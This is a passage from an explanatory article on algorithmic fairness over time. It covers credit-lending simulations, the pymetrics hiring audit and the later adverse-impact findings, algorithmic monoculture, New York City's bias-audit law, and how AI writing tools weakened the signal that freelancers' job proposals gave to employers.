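When a default cost the lender four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average credit score of Black consumers, while equal opportunity had about the same effect on it as no rule. When a default cost ten times the profit, neither rule lowered the average score of the same borrowers. Without a rule, a lender facing such large losses approves few people, so a rule can increase its lending a lot before the group's average starts to fall.

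The score distributions and repayment rates in this experiment came from data, but the 75-point gain for repaying and the 150-point loss for defaulting were assumptions, and the results are sensitive to them. If repayment added only 37.5 points, a borrower would need an 80% chance of repaying to break even, the same chance at which the lender with the four-to-one losses breaks even. Without a fairness rule, this lender would already be at the peak of the curve, and any rule that made it lend more would lower the group's average score. If instead a default lowered a score by only 75 points, borrowers would break even at 50%, and the same rule would have much more room to raise that average.

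### Many rounds of lending

Liu and colleagues follow borrowers through only one round of loans. Research on long-term fairness extends the question to borrowers who apply again, with lower scores if they defaulted and higher scores if they repaid. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) defines long-term fairness as fairness over a period instead of in isolated decisions.

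*ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes lending simulations from *Fairness is not static*, a paper by D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues. A simulated bank lends to two groups over many steps, and each repayment or default changes the borrower's credit score. One version of the bank only maximises profit, while the other must also satisfy an equal opportunity rule at every step. The bank under the rule made significantly more loans to the group with lower scores, but the gap in scores between the groups grew wider than under the profit-maximising bank. The lower-scoring group was therefore better off in access to loans but worse off in average credit score. Srinivasan leaves open which measure should count, which seems right, since a credit score doesn't reflect what the borrower bought with the money.

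The simulated bank also met the rule at every step but not over all the steps combined. For example, a bank might approve 80% of the people who would repay in each group in the first year and 50% in the second, and so pass an annual audit both times. If group 1 has 150 such people in the first year and 50 in the second, while group 2 has 50 and then 150, the bank approves 145 of 200 in group 1 (72.5%) and 115 of 200 in group 2 (57.5%) over both years.

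The profit-maximising baseline, which has no fairness rule, causes no active harm in one round of lending but has long-run risks. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) models how approvals and refusals change a group's ability to repay. In that model, lenders that maximise returns separately for each group can produce a "Matthew effect", in which the group that starts ahead pulls further ahead.

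Whether a fairness rule helps or harms people can also depend on how they respond to it. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* reports on a 2020 study that compared a "leg-up" effect of favourable decisions with a "lack of motivation" effect. Fairness constraints helped only where the leg-up effect was stronger, and the same constraint could have opposite results in different settings.

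Some applicants may stop applying. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* (Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues) simulates people who opt out after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing what happens to their peers. If those who leave have low scores, the average among the remaining applicants rises even though nobody's score has changed. A lender that tracks only its applicants could mistake the higher average for an improvement in people's credit.

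### When fairer lending also pays the lender

Liu and colleagues compared fairness rules with a profit-maximising lender. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask whether a lender that gives fairness only a little weight would have done better, by its own standards, to give it more. Their lender minimises

(1 − λ) × its own loss + λ × unfairness,

where λ (lambda) is a fairness weight between 0 and 1. Tested on old data, a higher weight always means a loss for the lender that is at least as large. The researchers then let the loans change people's scores and measure both quantities again. Sometimes a higher weight turns out at least as good on both and better on one.

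The gain comes from applicants just below the lender's break-even point. In the main simulation, a default costs the lender five units and a repaid loan earns one, so the lender breaks even when a borrower has a five-in-six chance of repaying. A first loan to such a borrower neither makes nor loses money on average. If the borrower repays and their chance of repaying rises to 90%, a second loan earns 0.4 units on average. If they default, the lender can refuse them next time and lose nothing more. The expected gain from the second round is five sixths of 0.4, or about a third of a unit. A test on past records leaves this gain out.

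Valdrighi and colleagues simulated this with 500,000 applicants, using the 2003 credit scores. They measured unfairness by the rejection rate of the worse-off group, a standard they call Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls. When repayment added 75 points to a borrower's score and default removed 150, every fairness weight below about 0.19 did worse than some higher weight. At a weight of about 0.19, the cut-off for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, while the cut-off for white applicants did not change. When repayment added 150 points, every weight below about 0.27 did worse than some higher weight.

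The result did not hold when unfairness was measured by the gap between the groups' rejection rates. In the simulation, the lender narrowed that gap by refusing more white applicants. White applicants were the majority, so the profit lost on them outweighed the gain on Black applicants, and the lender did best by ignoring fairness.

These simulations also subtract 50 points from the score of everyone the lender rejects. Liu and colleagues assume that a rejection leaves the score unchanged, so a loan is better for the applicant's score than a rejection only when the chance of repayment is above 67%. The 50-point penalty lowers that threshold to 44%, which makes generous lending look much better for borrowers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a rejection can lower a score, but they describe the effect as small compared with that of a default.

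A lender can also gain from harm to borrowers. Valdrighi and colleagues tested an extreme case in which repayment adds nothing to a borrower's credit score and default removes 150 points. They judged the lender by accuracy, so refusing someone who would have repaid counted as an error. As the fairness weight rose from zero, the lender approved more Black applicants who were likely to default. These borrowers' scores fell, and so did their chances of repaying. The lender could then correctly refuse more of them, which improved its accuracy. The improvement disappeared when the researchers counted only profits and losses on actual loans.

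All of this covers a single round of score changes, and Valdrighi and colleagues leave repeated rounds to future work.

### Fair in training, unfair in use

In the examples so far, a lender satisfies a fairness measure while borrowers lose out. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) shows that a model can also fail a fairness measure after release because the decisions it informed helped people.

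In the paper's example, the task is to predict whether loan applicants will become homeowners. Without a loan, 30% of low-income applicants become homeowners. A loan multiplies their odds by ten, raising that share to 81%. In the training data, lenders approve 30% of low-income applicants, so about 45% of all low-income applicants become homeowners. A model that looks only at income predicts that low-income applicants won't become homeowners. This prediction is right 55% of the time in both groups, so the model satisfies a measure called equality of predictive values.

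Suppose loan officers use these predictions to find people who need help, and approve 90% of the low-income applicants in the disadvantaged group. About 76% of these applicants then become homeowners, so the model's negative predictions are right only 24% of the time for this group, but still 55% of the time for the other. By this measure the model has become unfair, even though the model and the applicants haven't changed and the disadvantaged group is better off.

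Mishler and Dalmasso prove that measures involving outcomes, such as error rates and predictive values, can change in this way whenever a model changes decisions. Demographic parity of the predictions still holds as long as the population stays the same, because it does not depend on outcomes. They recommend measures based on what would have happened without the intervention, in this case the loan. The loan officers' behaviour does not affect these measures, but nobody can observe what would have happened without a loan to people who got one.

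Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, object that a measure can survive deployment and still be uninformative. Demographic parity of predictions may hold for years while the gap in people's actual outcomes widens. They propose forecasting that gap before release. For a group a, the forecast is

P_post(y | a) = Σ P_pre(y | a, x, d) × P_pre(x | a) × P_post(d | a, x),

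where y is the outcome, x the person's details and d the decision. The sum runs over all combinations of details and decisions. Old data supply the first two factors. The last is the new policy, which its designers can write down.

The forecast is valid only under four conditions. The data must include everything that affected both past decisions and outcomes. The new policy must make only decisions that have been made before for similar people, so the forecast can't cover lending to the kinds of applicants the lender always rejected. A given decision must keep the same effect on similar people. Finally, the policy must not change the mix of people. Repeated lending breaks this last condition, because one round of loans changes the credit scores the lender sees in the next.

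Zezulka and Genin applied the method to job programmes for unemployed people in Switzerland, using records on 64,296 people from 2003. In the original data, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed. They estimated that vocational training and computer courses cut this risk by about 11 percentage points, while job search programmes raised it by about 3. They then simulated assigning places by predicted risk. The gap in long-term unemployment between women and men was larger when the predictions had to satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity than when they were unconstrained. The constraints understated women's risk by making it look more like men's, so women got fewer places in the effective programmes.

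### Replacing assumed effects with observed ones

The Swiss study estimates the effects of programmes from what happened to real people. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar method that a lender could use without a formula for Δ(x). The lender records a later outcome for each past applicant, such as their savings rate two years after the decision, and reweights these records to estimate what a new model would have caused. If the old model approved a certain kind of applicant 20% of the time and the new one would do so 60% of the time, each approved applicant of that kind counts three times. The method returns a new model only if a separate part of the data shows, at a confidence level the lender chooses, that the protected group's outcome would not fall below a set level. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

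This requires the old model to have had some chance of making each decision the new one might make. Weber and colleagues also assume that the world has not changed since the lender collected the data, which they note is a strong assumption when the outcome takes years to observe.

None of the lending results in this section comes from following borrowers after a loan. Liu and colleagues, D'Amour and colleagues, and Valdrighi and colleagues all chose the score changes rather than measuring them. The closest evidence comes from Monedo's randomly approved loans, 66% of which went bad. If repayment added 75 points to a borrower's score and default took away 150, those borrowers would have lost an average of about 74 points. But Monedo's repayment records can't confirm either score change or show how the borrowers would have fared without the money. To find out, a lender would have to approve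 some applicants near its cut-off at random and track the later scores, savings and debts of everyone in the trial, including the people it turned down, some of whom may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

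## Hiring tests that pass one model at a time

US employers also check whether software treats groups equally, and for hiring they have an official measure. The company pymetrics sold screening software to large employers. Applicants played short computer games, and a model compared their play with that of people already doing the job. pymetrics applied the official measure to its models before releasing them. Outside researchers have examined both that test and the models' later decisions about more than three million people.

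### The four-fifths rule

The adverse impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If software recommends 600 of 1,000 white applicants (60%) and 90 of 200 Black applicants (45%), the ratio for Black applicants is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule in US guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning.

A low ratio can arise by chance when few people apply, so investigators also test for statistical significance. Write s₁ and s₂ for the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ for the numbers of applicants, and p for the selection rate of both groups combined. Then

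z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

If the groups had the same chance of selection, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time. In the example it is −3.9. With the same rates but a tenth as many applicants, it would be −1.2, which could easily be due to chance.

A low ratio that is statistically significant can lead to an investigation, but it does not prove that the employer broke the law. A high ratio doesn't show that the software picks good workers.

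### The check before release

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), describes how pymetrics built and tested a model. The company trained the model to distinguish the game results of 50 to 100 of the employer's best workers in the role from those of a sample of past players meant to resemble likely applicants. It then tested the model on a "bias group" of more than 10,000 other past players who had reported their sex and race, with equal numbers from each group.

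The test used two cut-offs, one that half of the players passed and one that 30% passed. At each cut-off, pymetrics divided the lowest pass rate of any group by the highest. It released the model only if the ratio was at least 0.8 at both cut-offs. For example, if 55% of white players and 46% of Black players passed the first cut-off, the ratio would be 0.84. When a model failed, the company's data scientists looked for a different set of game features. If they found none that worked, they did not release a model.

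The same bias group was used to search for features and to run the final test. Some feature sets will pass partly because they happen to suit those players, so the ratio will tend to be a little lower among new people. With 10,000 players, this effect is probably small. The ratio could change more if the applicants for a particular job are unlike the bias group.

### The outside audit

A white paper by pymetrics (2023) compares auditing an AI system to safety-testing a new car before anyone drives it. Wilson and other researchers at Northeastern University audited the company's process in the summer of 2020. They read its source code, the records of seven finished models and the full data for one of them.

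The auditors tried to get a biased model through the test by supplying manipulated data about an employer's workers. Each time, the process either corrected the bias or refused to produce a model. They noticed that a data scientist could skip the test and upload a model, but the company required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. They also found that players from some groups skipped more games than others, but the company's way of filling in the missing results made no important difference to the ratios.

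pymetrics passed. In their report to the company, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues confirmed that its process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule". Their evidence for this came from bias groups, and they did not check the ratios among people who later applied for the jobs.

pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, which received all the money before the company saw the findings. Four pymetrics employees are also co-authors of the published paper, which states that they did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

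The contract limited what the auditors could question. They accepted the four-fifths rule as the standard and did not test combined groups such as Black women. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance. They also left out the company's yearly re-test of released models on real applicants.

That re-test mattered because Wilson and colleagues could not establish how closely the bias group resembled job applicants. Its members had all chosen to answer a survey about their sex and race, and had come to pymetrics by applying for jobs with its earlier clients. The company matched them to a new model by language and device type, and occasionally by region. It told the auditors that it withdrew and replaced any released model that failed the re-test, and they considered this a reasonable safeguard.

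### Four million real applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company could review the paper for confidential information but could not block it.

The researchers counted a score below 0.5 as a rejection. The average position drew 2,404 applications, so employers were unlikely to look at applicants the software did not recommend. On average, about 42% of applications were rejected in this sense.

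Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.90, well above the threshold. An earlier study by pymetrics researchers also combined all applications and found no ratio low enough to prompt scrutiny.

Combining results across positions can hide large differences between groups. Suppose an engineering model recommends 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, and a sales model does the reverse. If equal numbers from each group apply for each job, the combined rate is 50% for both groups, and the ratio of their rates is 1. For each model separately, the ratio is 0.67 (40% divided by 60%). The US guidelines apply to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues calculated a ratio for each position.

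| Level of analysis | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| All applications combined | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Average of the ratios at each position | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Occupational groups with a ratio below 0.8 | Architecture and engineering (0.65) | Architecture and engineering (0.79) |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |

The last row counts positions where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. With hundreds of positions, some would meet the usual standard of significance by chance, so the researchers used a stricter one that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. Under the usual standard, the counts would be 136 and 75.

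The 82 positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants applied for at least one of them. If the models for these positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants would have been recommended. The figure for Asian applicants is 29,320.

Adverse impact by sex alone was rare, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one. It was much more common for the combined race and sex groups that the pre-release test had left out. About half of Black women applied for at least one position with adverse impact against Black women.

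### How far the results contradict the test

pymetrics said that every model it released had a ratio of at least 0.8, and about one in ten of the positions with enough data fell below that for Black applicants. Some of this may come from differences in measurement. The company's test used cut-offs based on the share of players who passed, while Bommasani and colleagues used a fixed score of 0.5, and employers could choose their own cut-offs.

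Chance may also explain some of it. The significance test checks only whether two groups' selection rates differ, and a model with unequal rates can still satisfy the four-fifths rule. Suppose a model's true selection rates are 60% for white applicants and 49.2% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.82. If 500 white and 100 Black people apply, the measured ratio will fall below 0.8 about 40% of the time. The stricter standard removes only some of these cases.

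The company may also have withdrawn the models for some of the 82 positions after its own re-tests. Outsiders cannot calculate how far the ratios fell after release without each model's ratio in the bias group. Still, the results show that the test before release did not guarantee a ratio of 0.8 among actual applicants.

A closer test would score an employer's real applicants for a trial period without using the scores to make decisions. It would require data on their race, but employers could forbid pymetrics from asking for it. The company told its auditors that more than 75% of players answered its survey, but race is missing for about 60% of the applicants in the later records. The researchers could not calculate a ratio for Black applicants at more than half of the 1,746 positions because too few people reported their race. The company's yearly re-test would have had the same problem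 wherever the employer did not supply its own data.

### Small differences at successive stages

A model that satisfies the four-fifths rule is still usually only one stage in hiring. After the games, an employer might screen résumés and then hold interviews.

Suppose a hiring process has three stages, and 60% of the white applicants and 51% of the Black applicants who reach each stage pass it. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.85 at every stage, so each stage passes the four-fifths rule. Of 1,000 applicants from each group, 216 white applicants (1,000 × 0.6³) and 133 Black applicants (1,000 × 0.51³) pass all three. The ratio for the whole process is 0.85³, or about 0.61, which is below four-fifths, but testing each stage separately would not reveal this.

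The pymetrics records end with the software's recommendation, so they don't show whether recruiters widened or narrowed the gap in later stages.

### Rejected by every employer

Rejections can also accumulate across employers. Suppose the same people apply to ten employers, and each employer rejects half of them. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a given person is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If all ten use the same model and the same information about each applicant, they all reject the same 50%. A test of any one employer's model gives the same rejection rate and adverse impact ratio in both cases.

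Algorithmic monoculture is the use of the same or similar algorithms by many organisations. Bommasani and colleagues looked for its effects by counting people whom pymetrics did not recommend for any position they applied for. This happened to 10% of people with four applications and 4% of those with ten. If each decision were an independent coin toss, the shares would be about 6% and 0.1%. At every number of applications, the observed share was also higher than the researchers' own baseline, which used the actual rejection rate at each position.

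The 4% is about 21 of only 522 people. People also tend to stop applying once they find work, so those who reach a tenth application have probably had more rejections than a random group would.

Different employers rarely used the same model to judge the same person. Forty-two models were in use at more than one employer, but few people applied to two employers that shared one. More often, different models scored the same game results. Every position included the same twelve games, and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days instead of letting them play again.

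To see what would happen if people applied more widely, the researchers picked 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics score them with 495 models. Each of the 939 applicants with results was recommended by at least 52 models, so none was rejected by all of them.

Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones that had actually assessed that person, an average of about 145 models per person. They then drew models at random from each person's list. The share of people with no recommendation fell below 0.1% after 25 applications, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently.

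In the independent case, each further application roughly halves the group of people who still have no recommendation. In the simulation, the group shrank by a little under a quarter each time. If the same model screened every application, the group would never shrink. This result is stronger evidence than the 4% because the researchers chose people at random, so it does not depend on who kept applying.

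pymetrics could have run a similar simulation before releasing a new model. It already had game results from a large number of people and could score them with both the new model and its existing ones. Its test before release used only one model at a time.

### The comparison with 83,000 fictional applications

Bommasani and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment to check whether real employers decide independently when they don't share a vendor. Between 2019 and 2021, the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters had sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies and recorded which applications got a callback. Bommasani and colleagues treated applications with the same name and personal characteristics as coming from one person.

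About three quarters of the applications got no call, so many of these fictional people were rejected everywhere. Of those with two applications, 58.2% were rejected both times, compared with the 57.7% expected if the decisions were independent. Of those with ten, 3.2% were rejected every time, compared with an expected 6.4%, but that group had only 124 members. Overall, the researchers found no significant departure from independence.

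They suggest that the extra rejections at pymetrics may be a distinctive effect of having a single vendor assess everyone. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the economists designed their fictional applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ, so employers who assess them independently will still often agree about who is weak.

Differences between applicants can make rejection by every employer much more common, even when the employers share no software. Suppose employers reject half of the applicants 30% of the time and the other half 70% of the time. If ten employers judge each person independently, they will all reject (0.3¹⁰ + 0.7¹⁰) / 2, or 1.4%, of applicants. That is about fourteen times the 0.1% expected if every applicant had the same 50% chance of rejection. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of how good the applicants were, so they could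 not tell how much of the agreement between models was justified.

### Whether shared algorithms leave more people without work

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that monoculture, where employers share one hiring algorithm, does not exclude more people from work. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. With a shared ranking, the first employer hires the top candidate and the next hires the runner-up, so a candidate rejected by one employer can still be hired by another. With separate rankings, a person can be every employer's second choice and still get no job, because each employer hires a different favourite.

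They also doubt that passing the screening software does much for an applicant who isn't hired. The pymetrics records can't be used to refute this because they contain no hiring decisions. The result of 25 applications measures how hard it is to reach a human recruiter. If different applicants had reached recruiters, they might have taken the same jobs.

But the argument about runners-up does not apply to software with a fixed cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.5, a person who scores 0.45 still falls below it after stronger candidates find work, and the next employer with the same model will reject them too. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every employer hired everyone above a fixed score, more people would be hired when employers used separate algorithms, but they reply that this assumes there are more jobs to fill.

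The number of jobs filled may depend on whether employers share scores. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026) models employers who can interview only a limited number of people. Suppose five employers can each interview one person, and the best five candidates each have an 80% chance of passing. If all five employers interview the top candidate, at most one job is filled, and the expected number of hires is 0.8. If they each interview a different candidate, the expected number is 4. The paper shows that employers would do better to spread out, but that they can't easily learn from their own records which candidates their competitors are pursuing. The model allows only one round of interviews, and employers who could hold more rounds would fill some of the empty jobs.

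Hedden and Raghavan extend their case to groups, arguing that if algorithms are like random rankings, a shared one is no more likely than several separate ones to shut out everyone of a particular race. The pymetrics models did not behave like random rankings, since 82 positions had adverse impact against Black applicants and only 4 against white applicants. Applying through several models that share this tendency protects Black applicants less than applying through random ones would. But separate employers can also share a bias. In the experiment with fictional applications, employers discriminated against people with distinctively Black names in about 7% of positions.

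A shared algorithm could also reject the same people year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm would consider new qualifications and recent work. The pymetrics models assessed traits such as trust and willingness to take risks, using results that stayed fixed for 330 days. A new qualification would not have changed those results, and most job seekers can't wait a year.

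The records support Hedden and Raghavan on one point, that sharing an algorithm can make discrimination easier to detect. Researchers studied 156 employers through one company, pymetrics, and scored the same people with hundreds of models, which would be impossible with hundreds of separate recruiters. They could do this only because pymetrics chose to give them the data.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that separate algorithms make different mistakes, so together they contain more information than a single algorithm about who would do well. In their simulations, employers who used separate estimates hired better candidates than employers who shared a single estimate. Employers who shared the average of all the separate estimates did best. Averaging would probably help less at a company like pymetrics, whose models drew on largely the same games.

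### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires some of these tests. Employers may use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's official guidance (2023), an audit must calculate selection or scoring rates and adverse impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The audit therefore covers groups such as Black women, which the pymetrics check did not. The auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to stop using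 a tool with a bad result, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

Audits must normally use data from real candidates. If there are too few candidates for a statistically significant result, the auditor may use test data. The city's only requirement for test data is an explanation of where they came from. Auditors may not guess people's race or sex from other information.

Auditors can also combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if those employers hire for different kinds of job. An employer that contributed data or is using the tool for the first time can rely on such an audit. On the pymetrics records, this method would give a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and would not show the 82 positions with adverse impact. The guidance does not specify whether a vendor's separate models for each job count as one tool. Bommasani and colleagues recommend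 that auditors calculate ratios for each position.

Many employers publish no audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The others may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. As Consumer Reports explains in *New Research*, the law applies only if a tool's output is the sole or most important factor in a decision, or overrides other conclusions, including people's. An employer that says its recruiters weigh the score alongside other information can conclude that it needs no audit.

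The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticised how the city handled complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that city staff checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. The city received only two complaints in two years. Applicants rarely know why an employer rejected them, so a system that waits for complaints will miss most violations. The city has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

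## Job applications after applicants gained AI writing tools

Many employers judge applicants by what they write, and since late 2022 applicants have been able to have a language model write it for them. An employer's rule for choosing among applications can then stop working, even if it worked well on past records and the employer hasn't changed it. The best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where people bid for short jobs such as building a website.

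### Why a tailored letter can be informative

Suppose a letter tailored to a job post adds $5 to a freelancer's expected earnings. A strong programmer can write one in five minutes, which costs $3 of their time. A weak one needs fifteen minutes, which costs $9. Strong programmers will therefore write tailored letters and weak ones will send a standard letter, so an employer can use the letters to identify strong programmers, even if the job involves no writing.

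Economists call this costly signalling, an idea from a 1973 paper by Michael Spence. It works only if the signal costs some applicants more than others. If a tailored letter cost everyone $3, everyone would write one and employers would learn nothing from it. The same happens if a writing tool cuts everyone's cost to ten cents.

An employer who tested the rule "prefer tailored letters" on applications from 2021 would have found that it worked. Once applicants have AI writing tools, the same letter can come from a strong or a weak programmer. This is concept shift, as in the case of the borrowers who learned to raise their credit scores.

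### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies about 61,000 small coding jobs posted on the site between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. Each application consists of a price and a short written proposal. The paper compares jobs posted before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 with later ones, mostly from March 2024 onwards.

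They used a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, to grade how well each proposal fitted its job post. It answered nine questions with a score of 0, 1 or 2. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the post, and four were about general quality, such as grammar. The total was

s = (18/28) × (2 × tailoring points + general points),

which runs from 0 to 18. A proposal got no tailoring points if it was more than 96% the same as another one by the same worker. On a small sample, the model's grades differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' grades differed from each other.

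Employers can't see how long a worker spent on a proposal. Galdin and Silbert used the site's click records to measure this effort as the time from first opening the job post to applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

The study estimated how much a higher tailoring score raised a worker's chance of getting the job, and how large a price cut would have had the same effect. Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher was worth as much as a $25.67 price cut. Afterwards, it was worth $14.85. The value of a single point fell by a larger proportion, from about $9 to about $3, because scores had become more spread out and a standard deviation covered more points. Tailoring had become a weaker signal, but employers were still willing to pay something for it.

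| | Before ChatGPT | After | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to employers of one standard deviation more in score | $25.67 | $14.85 | Estimated from real hiring decisions |
| Change in score when the same worker spends twice as long | +0.43 | +0.35 without the site's AI tool, −0.24 with it | Estimated from real applications |
| Change in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point | +1.7 percentage points | About zero | Estimated from real job results |
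| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | Baseline | 19% less often | Simulated, with no written signal |
| Hiring of the least able fifth of workers | Baseline | 14% more often | Simulated, with no written signal |

A five-star job is one that the worker completed and the employer gave the top rating. Only hired workers have these results, and the later sample includes only 1,659 of them. But even the top of the later estimate's margin of error is about half a percentage point for each extra point of score, well below the earlier estimate of 1.7 percentage points.

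The time a worker spent applying predicted a five-star job almost as well after ChatGPT as before. Allowing for price, reputation and other differences, workers who spent twice as long applying were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to do a five-star job before ChatGPT and 3.2 points more likely after. Careful applicants still did better work, but their proposals no longer set them apart. The default models that Kiefer and Mayock studied may have failed in a similar way, because they relied on proxies whose link to the real cause of default had changed.

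### The simulated effect on who gets hired

These comparisons don't measure how much the loss of the signal changed who got work, because language models may also have changed which jobs employers posted and how productive workers were. The average number of applications per job also rose, from 29 to 63. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a structural model, a set of equations for how workers and employers make decisions, and fitted it to the data from before ChatGPT.

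In the model, each worker has an ability and a cost of doing the job, and decides how much to charge and how much effort to put into the proposal. Able workers find this effort easier. Workers know their own ability, but employers and researchers can't observe it directly, so Galdin and Silbert inferred it from the prices and effort workers chose. The estimated correlation between a proposal's score and its writer's ability was 0.55. Workers' profiles, including their reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

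In a calculation of whom employers would hire without the written signal, the most able fifth of workers got 19% fewer jobs. Employers had little else to judge ability by, so they gave more weight to price. Able workers tended to have slightly higher costs, which made it harder for them to compete on price.

The 19% and 14% figures depend on the model's assumptions and describe a market in which proposals give employers no information. Real employers still gave some weight to proposals in 2024, so the actual effect of the weaker signal by then was probably smaller.

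In the simulation, employers as a group hired less able workers but paid about 5% less, and they came out very slightly ahead. Most of the loss fell on workers. In the real data, the share of jobs that led to a hire was 97% of its earlier level, and the completion rate was 99%. A site that tracked only those two rates would have seen little sign that proposals had become less informative.

### The launch of a writing tool on the same site

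Freelancer.com launched an AI writing tool in April 2023 and offered it only to members on certain paid plans. Employers couldn't see who had it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) compared how outcomes changed for workers with and without access, using 5 million cover letters from an eight-month period. They measured how closely a letter was tailored to the job post by how many distinctive words the two shared.

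Using the AI writing tool raised the tailoring of applications by 1.36 standard deviations. It also raised the chance of a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, by an estimated 3.56 percentage points from a base of about 7%. The evidence for the callback gain is fairly weak, because the gain was statistically significant only at the 10% level. The gain also faded after two months.

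The letters became less useful to employers at the same time. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51%, and that between tailoring and job offers by 79%, although workers had used the tool for only 17% of letters. A trial that gave the tool to some workers and compared their callbacks with everyone else's could have made it look successful, but would not have measured this loss to employers. Some of the measured gain could also have come at the expense of workers without the tool, who became less likely to get hired in simulations by Cui and colleagues.

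Employers turned to evidence that is harder to produce with AI. The correlation between a worker's past reviews and callbacks rose by 5%. In the data Galdin and Silbert used, the value of a reputation score one standard deviation better rose from about $28 to $46. Cui and colleagues note that this shift may favour established workers over newcomers, who have no reviews yet.

Cui and colleagues also found that workers got more job offers when they spent longer editing the tool's drafts, even in comparisons between applications by the same worker. Galdin and Silbert found that AI-written proposals tended to score lower when workers spent longer on them. Both findings can be true if editing improves a proposal in ways that employers notice but the scores don't measure.

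The two studies agree closely, but they cover the same site and overlapping periods, so they are weaker evidence about other job markets than two independent studies would be. Neither can fully rule out the possibility that employers began to care less about ability itself. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) found signs of this in 2.26 million contracts from 2021 to March 2026 on Upwork, a similar site. After ChatGPT's release, workers' education, experience, ratings and other profile information became about 8% less important for predicting demand in the job categories most exposed to AI, relative to unexposed ones. Price became about 1% more important. The paper attributes these changes to AI making different people's work more alike, which gives clients less reason to pay for the better worker.

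That could account for part of the fall in what employers paid for tailoring. It doesn't as easily explain why tailoring stopped predicting five-star jobs while effort still predicted them.

### When AI help hides ability and when it reveals it

AI writing help does not necessarily make job applications less informative. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study by Bo Cowgill, Natalia Berg-Wright and Pablo Hernandez-Lagos, presents a theory in which the effect depends on whether strong or weak applicants gain more from the help. Benzell and Fradkin interviewed Cowgill, of Columbia Business School, about the study in a podcast episode of the same name.

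Write a for an applicant's ability, q for the quality of their application without AI, and b for the boost from AI. Then

Cov(a, q + b) = Cov(a, q) + Cov(a, b).

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Suppose a strong applicant's letter is worth 8 points and a weak applicant's is worth 4. If AI adds 1 point to the strong letter and 4 to the weak one, the gap shrinks from 4 points to 1, and small errors in judging the letters can reverse their order. If AI instead adds 3 points to the strong letter and 1 to the weak one, the gap grows to 6, and the employer should want every applicant to use it.

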